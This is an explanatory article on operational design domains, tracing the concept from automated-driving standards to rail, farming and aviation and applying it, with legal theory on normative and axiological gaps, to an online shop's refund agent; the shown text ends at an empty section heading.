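# Operational design domains for AI agents: limiting what an agent can meet so that its rules suffice

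## What an operational design domain is, and why it is proposed for software agents

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers have designed an automated system. The term comes from automated driving. For example, a manufacturer may build a car that drives itself on motorways, in daylight and dry weather. Outside those conditions, the car must hand over to a person or stop. Engineers have since applied the idea to trains and farm machines, and some researchers now propose it for software agents. These are programs, usually built on a language model, that choose actions and carry them out through tools such as a database, an email account or a payment system.

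### Rules that run out

The proposal addresses a problem with written rules. A company that deploys an agent usually gives it a norm base, meaning an explicit set of permissions, prohibitions and obligations. An online shop's customer-service agent, for example, might be allowed to refund orders for 30 days and required to refuse afterwards. It must return the money to the original means of payment, and it must not discuss a customer's account with anyone else. These rules cover most messages. But suppose a woman asks for a refund on her late father's last parcel, which arrived after his funeral, and his bank has closed the account he paid from. The agent cannot follow the payment rule, and no other rule covers where the money should go. Another customer reports on day 40 that a heater has scorched his wall. The rules require the agent to refuse a refund, but they don't address the danger,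 which is the most important part of the message.

Both are unruled cases, meaning situations for which the norm base has no answer, or has one that ignores a feature that matters. Novel cases are situations that its writers did not foresee. The two categories overlap a good deal but are not the same. A payment service that opens next year is novel, but the rule about the original means of payment covers it well enough. The shop's lawyers may have foreseen bereavement and left it out because they could not agree on a rule.

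The shop can respond by writing more rules, one for bereavement and another for dangerous goods. Each new rule settles the case that prompted it, usually after that case has gone wrong, and may conflict with an older rule. For example, a bereavement exception would conflict with the ban on discussing a customer's account with anyone else. Alternatively, the shop can limit the agent to ordinary refund requests from the logged-in account holder for orders less than 30 days old, and have staff handle everything else. The same short list of rules then has a fair chance of covering the requests the agent handles.

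That second course requires available staff and a way to recognise that the woman's message is not an ordinary refund request, although it contains the word "refund" and comes from her father's account. Vehicle engineers have worked on similar problems for more than a decade, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

### The definition in driving

SAE International, an engineering association that writes standards for the vehicle industries, gives the standard definition of an ODD in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. It defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or a single feature of one, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions can concern weather, geography, time of day, traffic or the road itself, among other things. The first edition, published in 2014, used "driving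 mode" instead, but the committee dropped the term as imprecise because it leaves out many relevant conditions.

J3016 gives the example of a vehicle that operates only within a defined military base, only in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour. In another example, a truck collects parts from a sea port and takes them by day along a prescribed route to a distribution centre 30 miles away. Each feature has exactly one ODD, however many variables define it, and works as designed only when all of them meet their criteria. The vehicle on the base would therefore be outside its ODD at midnight, even at 20 miles per hour, or at noon if it were travelling at 30.

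J3016 also sorts driving automation into six levels, according to what the system does and what it leaves to a person. Up to Level 2, a human driver does part of the driving and supervises the rest. From Level 3, the system does all of the driving while it is switched on. A Level 3 system needs a person ready to take over on request, whereas a Level 4 system can bring the vehicle to safety without one. Both have a limited ODD. J3016 describes them as designed to monitor and enforce the ODD's limits, though it classifies systems and imposes no requirements. A Level 5 system has no such limits, but it is only expected to handle conditions that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage, so it may still pull over and wait for a white-out snowstorm to pass.

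The level of automation and the domain are in principle independent, and this part of J3016 bears most directly on software. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, which is comparatively easy because they follow a fixed course behind physical barriers that keep out traffic and weather. A Level 3 car on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, has to meet much harder technical demands, even though a person stands by to take over. Similarly, an unsupervised agent with a very narrow job could be easier to make safe than a supervised one with access to all of a company's systems. But the online shop can't rely on a physical barrier and has to build one out of software and, in part, out of judgements about what a message means.

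Two further remarks in J3016 give reasons not to read too much into a declared domain. Manufacturers may draw an ODD narrowly for business reasons, such as revenue or risk management, unrelated to what the technology can do. A level of driving automation also records the manufacturer's design intention, which SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could verify. An ODD likewise records only an intention until someone tests the system inside it.

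The April 2021 edition is still current, and SAE International's catalogue lists nothing later, but a revision is under way. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a technically equivalent text jointly with SAE, and the record for ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) is now marked "to be revised". The German standards body's project page for the successor, DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, gives August 2023 as the start of the work.

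An ODD exit occurs when conditions are no longer within the ODD. Fallback is what a person or the system does after an ODD exit or a failure. Fallback aims for the minimal risk condition, which in driving is a stable, stopped vehicle.

J3016 allows a system some delay in responding when it leaves its operational design domain. For example, when a Level 3 motorway feature that needs visible lane lines reaches a short stretch where the paint has worn away, it may continue for a while using its map and the vehicle ahead, and ask the driver to take over only if the lines stay hidden for longer. The system itself thus determines when a change in conditions calls for fallback. This is sensible on a road with patchy paint, but a system that misreads its surroundings will probably also misjudge when it has left its domain.

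### What the system was designed for, and what it meets

The ODD is easy to confuse with the operational domain, which is the set of conditions that the system actually meets. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) separates the two and divides the operational domain further. The target operational domain is the set of conditions in the place where an operator means to use the system, and the current operational domain is the set of conditions around the vehicle at this moment. The ODD specifies a system, whereas the target domain describes an environment in which many different systems may have to work. ISO adds that in practice no ODD definition covers everything that can occur in the target domain, so it asks for an objective boundary between the two and a fallback manoeuvre when the vehicle exits the ODD.

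People who work with these terms still mix them up. FAME's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated mobility, lists current and target operational domain as synonyms of ODD. But according to another entry in the same glossary, FAME's *Target operational domain (TOD)* (2024), the target domain may include conditions outside the ODD, so the two terms can't be synonyms. ISO's text is also inconsistent, first stating that the target domain will often be larger than the ODD, and a few lines later that the ODD can generally be expected to include everything in the target domain. The best way to reconcile these statements is probably to read the first as an observation about what tends to happen and the second, as ISO itself suggests, as a requirement on systems that operate in the target domain.

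The confusion matters because test results obtained inside the ODD say little about performance in the world. Let *q* be the share of situations that fall outside the ODD, and let *p*(in) and *p*(out) be the failure rates inside and outside it. The failure rate in actual use is then

(1 − *q*) × *p*(in) + *q* × *p*(out).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop's agent mishandles 1% of ordinary refund requests and 40% of other messages, which make up a tenth of the total. The overall failure rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%, nearly five times the rate the shop measured inside the domain. More than four-fifths of the failures come from messages the agent should never have handled, so further work on refund requests would hardly help. The shop would do better to detect the other messages or keep them away from the agent.

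"The agent handles refunds" can mean that the developers designed and tested the agent for refund requests, or that it receives only refund requests. Customers and anyone else who can send the agent text decide what it receives, and they may not know what it was designed for.

The opposite mistake is to let the ODD gradually expand to cover whatever the agent happens to meet. If the agent answers product safety questions for a month without complaint, staff may come to regard such questions as part of its domain. But nobody designed or tested the agent for these questions, and a month without complaints is weak evidence about rare, serious cases like the heater.

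### From roads to other machines

Automated driving is still a new field to copy from. A UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving only in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Even so, other industries have already borrowed the ODD, and each has had to change it somewhat.

In rail, the German specification DIN DKE SPEC 99004 (2025) defines the ODD for AI systems in general, not only for driving. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) explains why engineers at the train manufacturer Alstom want an ODD. Railways currently confine AI to functions that are not critical to safety. The most critical functions must fail hazardously less than once in 100 million hours, while developers of AI models typically aim for 80 to 99% accuracy, and the models remain vulnerable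 to inputs unlike their training data. An ODD cannot close that gap on its own, but it can keep a model away from inputs on which nobody has evaluated it.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues take their example from a project on weld inspection, in which a model looks for defects in photographs. Domain experts set the acceptable conditions for the image: its brightness, a rotation of at most 30 degrees either way, and a displacement of the workpiece of up to 5 millimetres. The domain here describes the data that enter a piece of software rather than the conditions on a road. They suggest that the approach from automated driving could apply to all uses of AI, but they state this as a belief and do not test it. The weld example is also an easy case, because a rotation angle is simple to measure and a customer's message has no comparable scale.

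In *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain*, Felske, Redenius and colleagues (2025) argue that the operational design domain used for road vehicles does not suffice for farm machines, because a farm machine drives in order to do something else. A combine harvester threshes while it moves, the work constrains its speed and path, and soil, crop type and growth stage affect the result. They therefore add a seventh layer, for the work process, to a six-layer model from driving research that covers such things as road layout, moving objects and weather. Software agents resemble the harvester more than the car in this respect. The shop's agent changes the records it works on, so a description of its domain has to include what it may do to them as well as the messages it receives.

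The same authors find the idea, though not always the name, in requirements for collision-avoidance systems in mines, where dust and terrain matter, and in a NATO standard on ground vehicle mobility, which estimates the probability that a vehicle can cross given terrain. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses the term in its guidance on machine learning. Software agents would be another extension of the idea, and several groups have already drafted domain descriptions for them.

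### Three conditions for a transfer

In *Defining the operating environment*, guidance for automated vehicles from a safety programme at the University of York, Hawkins asks developers to demonstrate that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If developers cannot demonstrate sufficient safety within the conditions, they may have to restrict them further. For ODDs to work for software agents, the agents must meet the same three requirements.

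Someone must be able to describe the domain precisely enough that two people would agree on whether a given case lies inside it. Vehicle engineers have detailed taxonomies for this, with units for rain and light, but Hawkins notes that none of them would claim to guarantee completeness. For an agent that reads free text, "an ordinary refund request" is a much vaguer category than "daylight".

The developer must also be able to enforce the boundary, or at least detect when the agent has crossed it. Some limits on software are easier to enforce than any limit on driving. For example, an agent without access to the payment system cannot make a payment. Limits that depend on what a message means are harder to enforce. If the same language model both answers messages and judges which are in scope, one misreading can make both the answer and the judgment wrong.

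The system also needs something safe to do outside its domain. A car can usually slow down and stop, and a stopped car is a fairly well understood hazard. The shop's agent can pass a message to staff, if staff are there to read it. But if it halts after cancelling an order and before refunding the money, it leaves the customer worse off than if it had never started, so its developers have to work out a safe state for each kind of task.

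## How a domain is described, and in what sense the description can be complete

Engineers describe a vehicle's domain by listing attributes, deciding which values of each lie inside the domain, and adding conditions that link attributes. This gives them a test that classifies any situation the list can describe as inside or outside the domain. Situations the list cannot describe are a separate, harder problem.

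### Choosing the attributes

ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes that writes data formats for vehicle testing, recommends taking the list from an outside source. One such source is the British Standards Institution's PAS 1883, a taxonomy that runs from broad headings down to particular items. ISO 34503, the international standard that distinguishes the ODD from the target domain, builds on the same taxonomy.

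ISO groups the elements of a domain under three main headings: scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery includes zones, drivable areas, junctions and temporary structures, each of which divides further. Junctions divide into roundabouts and intersections, and drivable areas into type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and data connections, and weather divides into temperature, wind, rain and snow. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. Sorting things under these headings takes some judgement. For example, a draft of the standard (ISO, 2022) counts a bridge that opens for ships as scenery because it changes state while staying in the same place.

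Under the draft's rules, naming an item in the taxonomy includes everything below it, so an engineer who lists rainfall has included heavy rain. If the system can cope only with light rain, which the draft defines as less than 2.5 mm an hour, the engineer has to list light rain specifically. Users may add attributes that the taxonomy lacks if they put each one in the right place, justify it and give an objective way to measure it.

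### From ranges to a test

A word such as "heavy" needs a numerical definition if people are to apply it consistently. ASAM's concept paper for OpenODD, a language for writing ODDs that a computer can evaluate, contains two definitions of heavy rain. One code example sets it at more than 5 mm an hour with drops larger than 1 mm, while a list of parameters drawn from an industry lexicon starts it at 7.6 mm an hour. Both are only illustrations, but a manufacturer using the first would class rain at 6 mm an hour with large drops as heavy, and a regulator using the second would class it as moderate. Writing definitions in code doesn't prevent mistakes either. The paper's limit for a label meaning "too cold" is 20 °C in one of its two trial syntaxes and −20 °C in the other, presumably by mistake, and both versions would run.

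In mathematical terms, the list of attributes defines a space of describable situations. If attribute *i* can take any value in a set *A*ᵢ, this space is the product

*X* = *A*₁ × *A*₂ × … × *A*ₙ,

and each situation *x* in it consists of *n* values, one for each attribute. The engineer picks an allowed set *R*ᵢ within each *A*ᵢ and writes conditions *c*₁, …, *c*ₖ, each of which is either true or false for a given situation. The ODD is then a membership function:

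*m*(*x*) = 1 if every value *x*ᵢ lies in *R*ᵢ and every condition *c*ⱼ(*x*) is true; otherwise *m*(*x*) = 0.

ASAM explains the same idea by comparing an ODD to a database query that selects, from all possible situations, the ones that satisfy its conditions.

One example in ISO's draft is a system with a maximum speed of 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. The allowed range for speed is 0 to 70 km/h, the allowed values for rain are yes and no, and the condition is that either there is no rain or the speed is at most 40 km/h. A car doing 60 km/h in the rain is outside its ODD because it fails the condition, even though its speed and the weather are each allowed separately.

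Without conditions, an ODD would allow any permitted value of one attribute to combine with any permitted value of another. ASAM's paper illustrates why this is too crude with an example of joining two ODDs. One covers highways at up to 130 km/h in sunshine, and the other covers urban roads at up to 50 km/h in sun or rain. Merging them attribute by attribute would allow driving at 130 km/h on urban roads and driving on highways in the rain, neither of which the system was designed for. The joint ODD therefore uses conditions to tie the speed limit and permitted weather to the road type.

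The description can also include time. Under ISO's draft, a manufacturer can set the boundary at two minutes of heavy rain, so the description needs an attribute for how long the rain has lasted. Two moments that look the same from the car may then fall on different sides of the boundary.

ASAM wants every situation classified as either inside or outside the domain, even when the sensors suggest a 60% chance of fog. The concept paper allows probabilities, but only as an optional extension.

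### Restrictive and permissive defaults

A description based on a long taxonomy will not mention every item, so it needs a default for the rest. In ASAM's restrictive mode, items that are "not mentioned in the ODD description but are present in the ontology" are outside the domain, and in permissive mode they are inside it. "Ontology" here means the taxonomy together with the relations between its items. An ODD with no statements therefore admits nothing in restrictive mode and everything in the ontology in permissive mode. An OpenODD description only has to contain the mode and a reference to an ontology.

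For example, the taxonomy for a small shuttle on a university campus might have three attributes: road (campus road, public street), rain (none, light, moderate, heavy) and other road users (pedestrians, cyclists, cars). The value of the last attribute is the set of all users present, and every one of them has to be allowed. The engineers list campus roads, no rain, light rain and pedestrians as suitable and heavy rain as unsuitable, but they don't classify public streets, moderate rain, cyclists or cars.

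| Situation | Restrictive | Permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Campus road, light rain, pedestrians | In | In |
| Campus road, heavy rain, pedestrians | Out | Out |
| Campus road, light rain, pedestrians and a cyclist | Out | In |
| Public street, moderate rain, cars | Out | In |
| Campus road, dry, pedestrians and a delivery robot | Out | Out, but in once someone adds delivery robots to the taxonomy |

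In permissive mode the shuttle may drive among cars on a public street in moderate rain, because its ODD does not exclude those conditions. The delivery robot is not in the taxonomy, so ASAM puts it outside the ODD in both modes. The modes treat it differently only once someone adds it to the taxonomy. The restrictive ODD then still excludes delivery robots, while the permissive one admits them at once, although nobody has tested the shuttle with them. An update to a shared taxonomy could therefore widen every permissive ODD that refers to it, without any change by the owners. A permissive ODD also cannot exclude a condition that is missing from the taxonomy. In ASAM's example, it can rule out cloudbursts only after someone has added them to the list of rainfall types.

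ASAM's wording is not quite consistent here. Its paper also quotes guidance from Catapult, written for a British catalogue of driving scenarios, which calls it "unclear" whether a permissive ODD allows something that the ontology does not model. According to the guidance, a restrictive ODD does not raise this doubt, because engineers are unlikely to have designed a system specifically for a feature they did not foresee. This reasoning fits J3016's definition of an ODD well. ASAM suggests the restrictive mode, which software engineers would recognise as default-deny, as the general setting, and allows the permissive mode for wide domains. It advises stating numerical limits even in a permissive ODD, because one that omits lane width would on paper accept a lane 1.5 metres wide.

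The restrictive mode also seems to have a gap. ASAM's general rule keeps new items outside a restrictive ODD, but its inheritance rule passes suitability down the hierarchy. An ODD that lists T-junctions as suitable would therefore apparently include a new kind of T-junction later added under that heading.

Defaults also affect how people read each other's descriptions. ASAM compares a vehicle's ODD with a city's description of its own streets. The vehicle can't handle cyclists, dense traffic, fog or snow. The city rules out only lorries, so ASAM reads its list permissively and infers that cyclists may occur and that the vehicle isn't allowed to drive itself there. A restrictive reading would wrongly imply that the streets have no cyclists. The cautious default is therefore restrictive for what a system can handle and permissive for what a place may contain.

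### Complete relative to a list

ASAM distinguishes a complete list of attributes from a complete description of a domain. The list can't be complete, because vehicles drive in an open world and nobody can specify every aspect of it beforehand. ASAM cites a comment to this effect in PAS 1883, the source of most of its attributes. But a description can be complete relative to a given list if it places everything on that list inside or outside the domain. ASAM requires this of every ODD, while conceding that the underlying ontology "can never be exhaustive".

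Relative completeness means that the membership function *m*(*x*) has a value for every *x* in *X*. The default guarantees this by supplying an answer wherever the engineer has given none, but it does not enlarge *X*. A car meets situations in the world, and its sensors and software have to turn each one into a point in *X* by finding a value for every attribute. If *d*(*w*) is the description of a situation *w*, the test that runs in practice is *m*(*d*(*w*)). Two situations with the same description therefore always get the same answer, however much they differ in ways the list of attributes omits.

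The online shop would soon run into this problem. Suppose it describes its agent's domain by three attributes: the message comes from a logged-in account, the order is less than 30 days old, and the customer wants a refund. The woman who writes from her late father's account about a recent parcel meets all three. The restrictive mode doesn't help, because each listed attribute has an allowed value and the description has no attribute for bereavement. ASAM's rule does place her case outside a restrictive ODD in the sense that the shop didn't design the agent for it, since nobody listed bereavement as suitable. But a program can apply the rule only if something in its input registers the unlisted feature, as a camera might register an object that it can't classify. The restrictive default therefore covers every case as described, but it doesn't ensure that the description includes every relevant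 feature. The same is true of a norm base that has an answer for every listed case.

Adding attributes narrows the gap, but people may not think of the attributes that affect the machine. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper from the University of York, argue that people list the conditions they find difficult, such as fog or rain, whereas a learned component processes arrays of numbers and may fail for different reasons. They show an image-recognition model that labelled street art on a building as a bus. They also point to the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated driving system repeatedly changed its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and lost track of the pedestrian's path. Any ordinary list of road users includes pedestrians and bicycles, so a longer list would probably not have helped.

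Ryan and McDermid worry that a more detailed ODD can even do harm by giving engineers false confidence. They would rather probe the trained model to find where it works, then revise the description and the safety measures to match. They report no experiment and admit that they don't know how feasible this is. Still, their objection applies to any ODD for a learned system, including an agent built on a language model, whose behaviour might change with a difference in phrasing that no person would think to list.

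### Deriving the domain from recorded data

Experts can often give a sensible range for one parameter, but they find it much harder to write down how parameters depend on one another, as an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), Christensen, Köster and colleagues, who had aviation in mind, therefore construct the ODD from records of past operation.

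Their method treats every recorded condition as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. After removing near-duplicates, they centre a bell-shaped function *α*ᵢ on each remaining point. It equals 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. Its width depends on how close the neighbouring points are, so that well-covered regions fill in and isolated points have little influence. The affinity of any new condition *x* combines all *N* functions:

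*α*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *α*₁(*x*)) × (1 − *α*₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − *α*_N(*x*)).

If two recorded points contribute 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest contribute nothing, the affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the developers also have records of conditions known to be outside the domain, an algorithm narrows the nearby bells until the affinity at each of those points is below a fixed bound. Finally, the developers use held-back records to set a threshold *ζ*, so that only a chosen share of them, say 10%, has an affinity below it. A condition *x* belongs to the ODD if *α*(*x*) ≥ *ζ*. This is again a membership function, but nobody has to write the conditions that link the parameters.

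The main trial used two components of a future collision-avoidance system for aircraft, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres. The true domains of both are known, so Christensen and colleagues could check the method's results against them. They built the ODDs from 622,110 recorded states for the vertical component and 385,925 for the horizontal one, then tried a million test points. More than 99% of the points the method admitted were inside the known domain, compared with 79% and 74% if it had admitted every point. But at the calibrated threshold it admitted only 59% of the valid points for the vertical component and 46% for the horizontal one.

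These figures are consistent with the 10% budget for wrongly excluded conditions, because the budget applies to future conditions that resemble the recorded ones. The test points came from the whole known domain, large parts of which the records don't cover. The method treats those uncovered regions much as a restrictive default treats unmentioned items.

The new method is also good at finding holes in a domain. In another trial, the researchers withheld a region of the vertical component's data and tested points from it. A convex hull, the tightest shape without dents around the remaining data, wrongly admitted 55% of these points. The new method admitted 4.2%, and 0.55% once it had the region's points as known exclusions. Its results were less stable with more parameters and few data. In a sparse five-dimensional test with a fixed threshold of 0.5, the overlap between the derived domain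 and the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1, never exceeded 0.029 at the default width setting but reached 0.591 at another.

Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their ODD records where data are dense, not where operation is safe. Unsafe conditions in the records stay inside the domain unless someone has marked them as exclusions. If the shop derived its agent's domain from its logs, the product safety questions that the agent answered for a month without complaint would fall inside it. The trials drew their test points from the same processes as the data, so they provide no evidence about conditions that have since changed. People still choose the parameters, so a condition that differs from the records only in something nobody measured maps to a familiar point and gets a high affinity.

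### Testing against a probability distribution

A membership function treats every situation inside the domain alike, but some occur far more often than others, and this affects what a test result means. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs and measures 94% accuracy. Another reverses the numbers and measures 86%. Both testers worked correctly, but a customer in Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats at about three to four, would see 90.7%.

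Wiesbrock proposes attaching probabilities to the taxonomy. The items divide all situations in the ODD into classes, such as "dog, long snout, brown", and each class gets the probability that it occurs in the place of use. A railway line has too many combinations of weather, signals, crossings and people to list in a table, so the modeller gives the distribution of each attribute separately, for example how often the wind is strong, and describes the dependencies with simple functions. Algorithms then compute the joint distribution, and testers draw their cases from it at random. They can also re-weight older test results to match this distribution, as long as every class that matters contains some tests.

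Random drawing makes it possible to say when testing may stop. Suppose that the highest tolerable failure rate is *p*₀ and the developers expect the true rate *p* to be about half of that. The number of tests needed is

*n* ≥ (*z*₁₋α √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *z*₁₋β √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)))² / (*p* − *p*₀)²,

where *α* and *β* are the accepted probabilities of wrongly rejecting and wrongly accepting the system, and the *z* values are the corresponding points on the normal distribution. For *p*₀ = 1% and error probabilities of 5% each, this gives about 3,100 tests. For *p*₀ = 10⁻⁸, which Wiesbrock uses as an example requirement for detecting people on railway tracks, it gives about 3 billion. He recommends combining the method with simulation, and at such rates there is hardly an alternative.

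An average over the whole ODD can also hide a failure in one part of it. In Wiesbrock's example, a system misses people with light skin in 10⁻¹⁰ of cases and people with dark skin in 2 × 10⁻⁸. If both groups are equally common, the average is about 10⁻⁸, and the system nominally passes. He therefore fixes the attribute, recomputes the distribution of the others, and tests each group against the requirement separately.

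The method assumes that the taxonomy covers the ODD completely, although ASAM says no taxonomy can completely cover the world. It also assumes that the classes are fine enough for the failure rate to be about the same throughout each one. Wiesbrock concedes that engineers can hardly achieve this systematically, but argues that a rough model of the population is still better than none. Cases like Ryan and McDermid's street art break the assumption about failure rates, because a class such as "building, daylight, dry" could contain both plain walls and a wall that the model mistakes for a bus.

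Unseen conditions are a more basic difficulty. The probabilities of the listed classes add up to 1, so a situation that fits none of them has probability zero in the model, and no random draw can produce it. People discover the omission only when they try to classify a real situation and find no class for it. In the earlier formula for the failure rate in actual use, the method can give a good estimate of *p*(in), the failure rate inside the domain, but no estimate of *q*, the share of situations outside it.

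## Why a smaller domain makes a set of rules more complete

The idea that a short list of rules suffices in a narrow domain requires an exact definition of "suffices". The legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin gave one in *Normative Systems* (1971), which examines what lawyers mean when they claim that the law has a gap. Their definitions apply to an online shop's refund policy as well as to a civil code. Rodríguez's *Lagunas axiológicas y relevancia normativa* (1999) explains the definitions with examples and disputes some of the details.

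### Two kinds of gap

Alchourrón and Bulygin start from a list of properties, such as whether the buyer of a house acted in good faith. Each combination of present and absent properties is a case, so *n* properties give 2ⁿ cases, which together form the universe of cases. The universe of solutions for a single action contains three full answers: the action is obligatory, forbidden or optional. A norm base is complete relative to a universe of cases if it links every case to a solution.

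A case without a solution is a normative gap. Rodríguez takes an example from the Argentine civil code, in which someone transfers a house that belongs to somebody else. Whether the true owner could recover the house from the new possessor depended on whether the person who transferred it acted in good faith, whether the new possessor did, and whether the new possessor paid. These three properties make eight cases, and the code had no solution for the one in which both acted in good faith and the new possessor paid.

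Restricting the universe of cases never adds a gap, because every case in the smaller universe was already in the larger one, but it may not remove any either. If a court heard only disputes in which both parties had acted in good faith, two cases would remain, one with payment and one without, and the code would have no solution for the one with payment. If that was the code's only gap, the share of cases without a solution would rise from one in eight to one in two. A smaller domain helps only when its boundary excludes the gaps, so whoever draws the boundary needs some idea of where the gaps are.

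In an axiological gap (one concerning values), the rules do give a solution, but a bad one, because the people who wrote them ignored a property that should have made a difference. Alchourrón and Bulygin's example is a 1927 German criminal case. A doctor had performed an abortion to save the life of a woman whose pregnancy had made her suicidal. The penal code made abortion a crime in all circumstances. The court held that the code had a gap, filled it by stretching an article on necessity, and acquitted him. Alchourrón and Bulygin thought that the article didn't apply, since it excused only people who acted against a present danger to themselves or a relative. They thought the code had a clear solution, which the judges rejected as unjust.

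A property is relevant in a system of rules if two cases that differ only in that property have different solutions. Alchourrón and Bulygin's "thesis of relevance" identifies all such properties, and their "hypothesis of relevance" identifies the properties that ought to be relevant. If the hypothesis includes a property that the thesis lacks, the system has at least one axiological gap. In the German case, the judges' hypothesis included danger to the woman's life, but the code's thesis did not.

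Finding a normative gap seems to take only a careful look at the rules, without the value judgement needed to choose a hypothesis of relevance, but the legal theorist Ricardo Caracciolo disputes this. Suppose a shop's only rule is that the agent must not refund items costing 100 dollars or more. Caracciolo would argue that calling cheaper items a gap assumes that people who mention a property in their rules ought to deal with its absence too. Rodríguez replies that the rules contain no norm about cheaper items, and that this is a fact whatever anyone thinks the rules should contain. Still, he agrees that the line between completeness as a purely rational ideal and completeness as a demand on the lawmaker is very thin. The demand is at least reasonable for a shop, and it is easy to meet when there are few cases.

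Both kinds of gap count as unruled cases. A rule can be harsh without having either. If the shop considered dangerous heaters and still decided to refuse all refunds after 30 days, its policy has no gap there, and a customer who objects is disagreeing with the shop's values.

### Sixteen cases and four

Suppose the shop's refund agent works with four yes-or-no properties: whether the customer bought the item within the last 30 days, whether the item has come back, whether it cost less than 100 dollars, and whether the request comes from the account holder. That gives 2⁴ = 16 cases. The eight in which someone else makes the request are hard to handle, because that person may be a spouse, a carer or a thief, and the agent must not discuss the account with any of them. Expensive items raise other questions, such as who inspects a 900-dollar laptop before the shop pays the refund.

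If the shop restricts the domain to account holders and items under 100 dollars, it fixes two of the properties and leaves four cases.

| Bought within 30 days | Item returned | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Refund to the original means of payment |
| Yes | No | Send a return label and withhold the refund until the item arrives |
| No | Yes | Refuse the refund and send the item back |
| No | No | Refuse the refund |

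These rules cover every case in the smaller universe, and a staff member can check them in a minute. Each yes-or-no property that the boundary fixes halves the number of cases, so fixing six of ten properties would reduce 1,024 cases to 16.

But completeness in this sense is very easy to achieve. The shop could keep all 16 cases and add a rule to refuse whatever the other rules don't cover, which would leave no normative gap in a domain of any size. The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen thought that every legal system has such a rule built in, because the law permits whatever it doesn't forbid. Alchourrón and Bulygin answered that "permits" is ambiguous. An action is negatively permitted if the system contains no norm against it, and positively permitted if the system contains a norm that allows it. Kelsen's principle is trivially true of negative permission, but then it closes no gaps. It is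 true of positive permission only if somebody has enacted a norm to that effect. *On Coherence as a Formal Property of Normative Systems* (Ratti and Rodríguez, 2015) shows that the two kinds of permission coincide only where the system is both consistent and complete.

If an agent's rules don't ban sending a customer a voucher, that doesn't mean they permit it. The agent's developers have to choose a rule for such cases, much as whoever writes a domain description has to choose between a restrictive and a permissive default.

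Ratti and Rodríguez also note that if a contradiction implies everything, an inconsistent system is automatically complete. So if a bereavement exception contradicted the shop's ban on discussing accounts, there would be no normative gap, but the agent still couldn't follow both rules.

A smaller domain may have an advantage because staff can check its cases individually. With four cases, they can go through them one at a time and ask what might make each answer wrong. Having some solution for every case can't be the advantage, because a catch-all refusal provides that in a large domain too, even for cases nobody has thought about.

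Fixing one property also makes others irrelevant if they matter only when it varies. If every request comes from the account holder, the shop doesn't have to ask whether the writer has a power of attorney or is divorcing the customer. For items under 100 dollars, it can mostly ignore credit agreements. The shop may never have listed these properties, so narrowing the domain protects it from some of its own oversights. This is probably the best reason to expect fewer axiological gaps in a small domain, though some may remain.

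### A property nobody listed

Suppose a customer sends back a 60-dollar kettle eight days after buying it, asks for a refund, and dies before the warehouse confirms that the kettle has arrived. All four properties are still present, so the agent sends 60 dollars to a bank account that is about to close and emails the customer to say that it hopes to see him again soon.

If the shop adds "the account holder has died" as a fifth property, the four cases inside the domain become eight. The rules still give a solution for each, because a rule for an undivided case applies to both halves. Dividing cases more finely therefore never creates a normative gap. But the same solution may not suit both halves. If the account holder has died, the shop should probably hold the money until staff find out who is handling the estate. Nobody could have found this axiological gap by checking the table, because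 the table left out that property.

The request from the woman using her late father's account is a different problem, because it is outside the domain and the login check wrongly let it in. A better identity check would catch it, but would not help with the kettle refund, because the customer made that request himself.

Guastini (2020), in *Variaciones sobre temas de Carlos Alchourrón y Eugenio Bulygin*, argues that the same gap can be normative on one interpretation of the rules and axiological on another. If "account holder" includes heirs, the four-case table has a solution for the woman, but it ignores her father's death, so the gap is axiological. If the term excludes heirs, the table has no solution for her, and the gap is normative.

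People can also close a gap by interpreting the rules. A law of Bologna prescribed the severest punishment for anyone who shed blood in the streets. The jurist Pufendorf held that it didn't apply to a surgeon who opened the veins of someone who had collapsed there. Rodríguez thinks a reading like Pufendorf's can reconstruct what the lawmakers valued, which one can check against the other laws they passed. But he warns that lawyers who claim to interpret a lawmaker's intention are often passing off their own values as the lawmaker's, because it is hard to prove what the lawmaker would have decided.

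A shop that lets its agent read exceptions into the refund table runs the same risk. The agent might infer that the shop wouldn't want to send money to a dead man's account, but it might also infer that the shop wouldn't mind a refund on day 45 for a customer with a moving story. Ruiz Manero (2010), in a reply to Alchourrón and Bulygin, describes law as having two levels, rules and the principles underlying them, and redefines both kinds of gap to match. The shop could likewise write down the reasons for its rules. The agent could then interpret those reasons instead of guessing, but it would again have to make the judgement calls that the shop narrowed the domain to avoid.

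### Counting what is left

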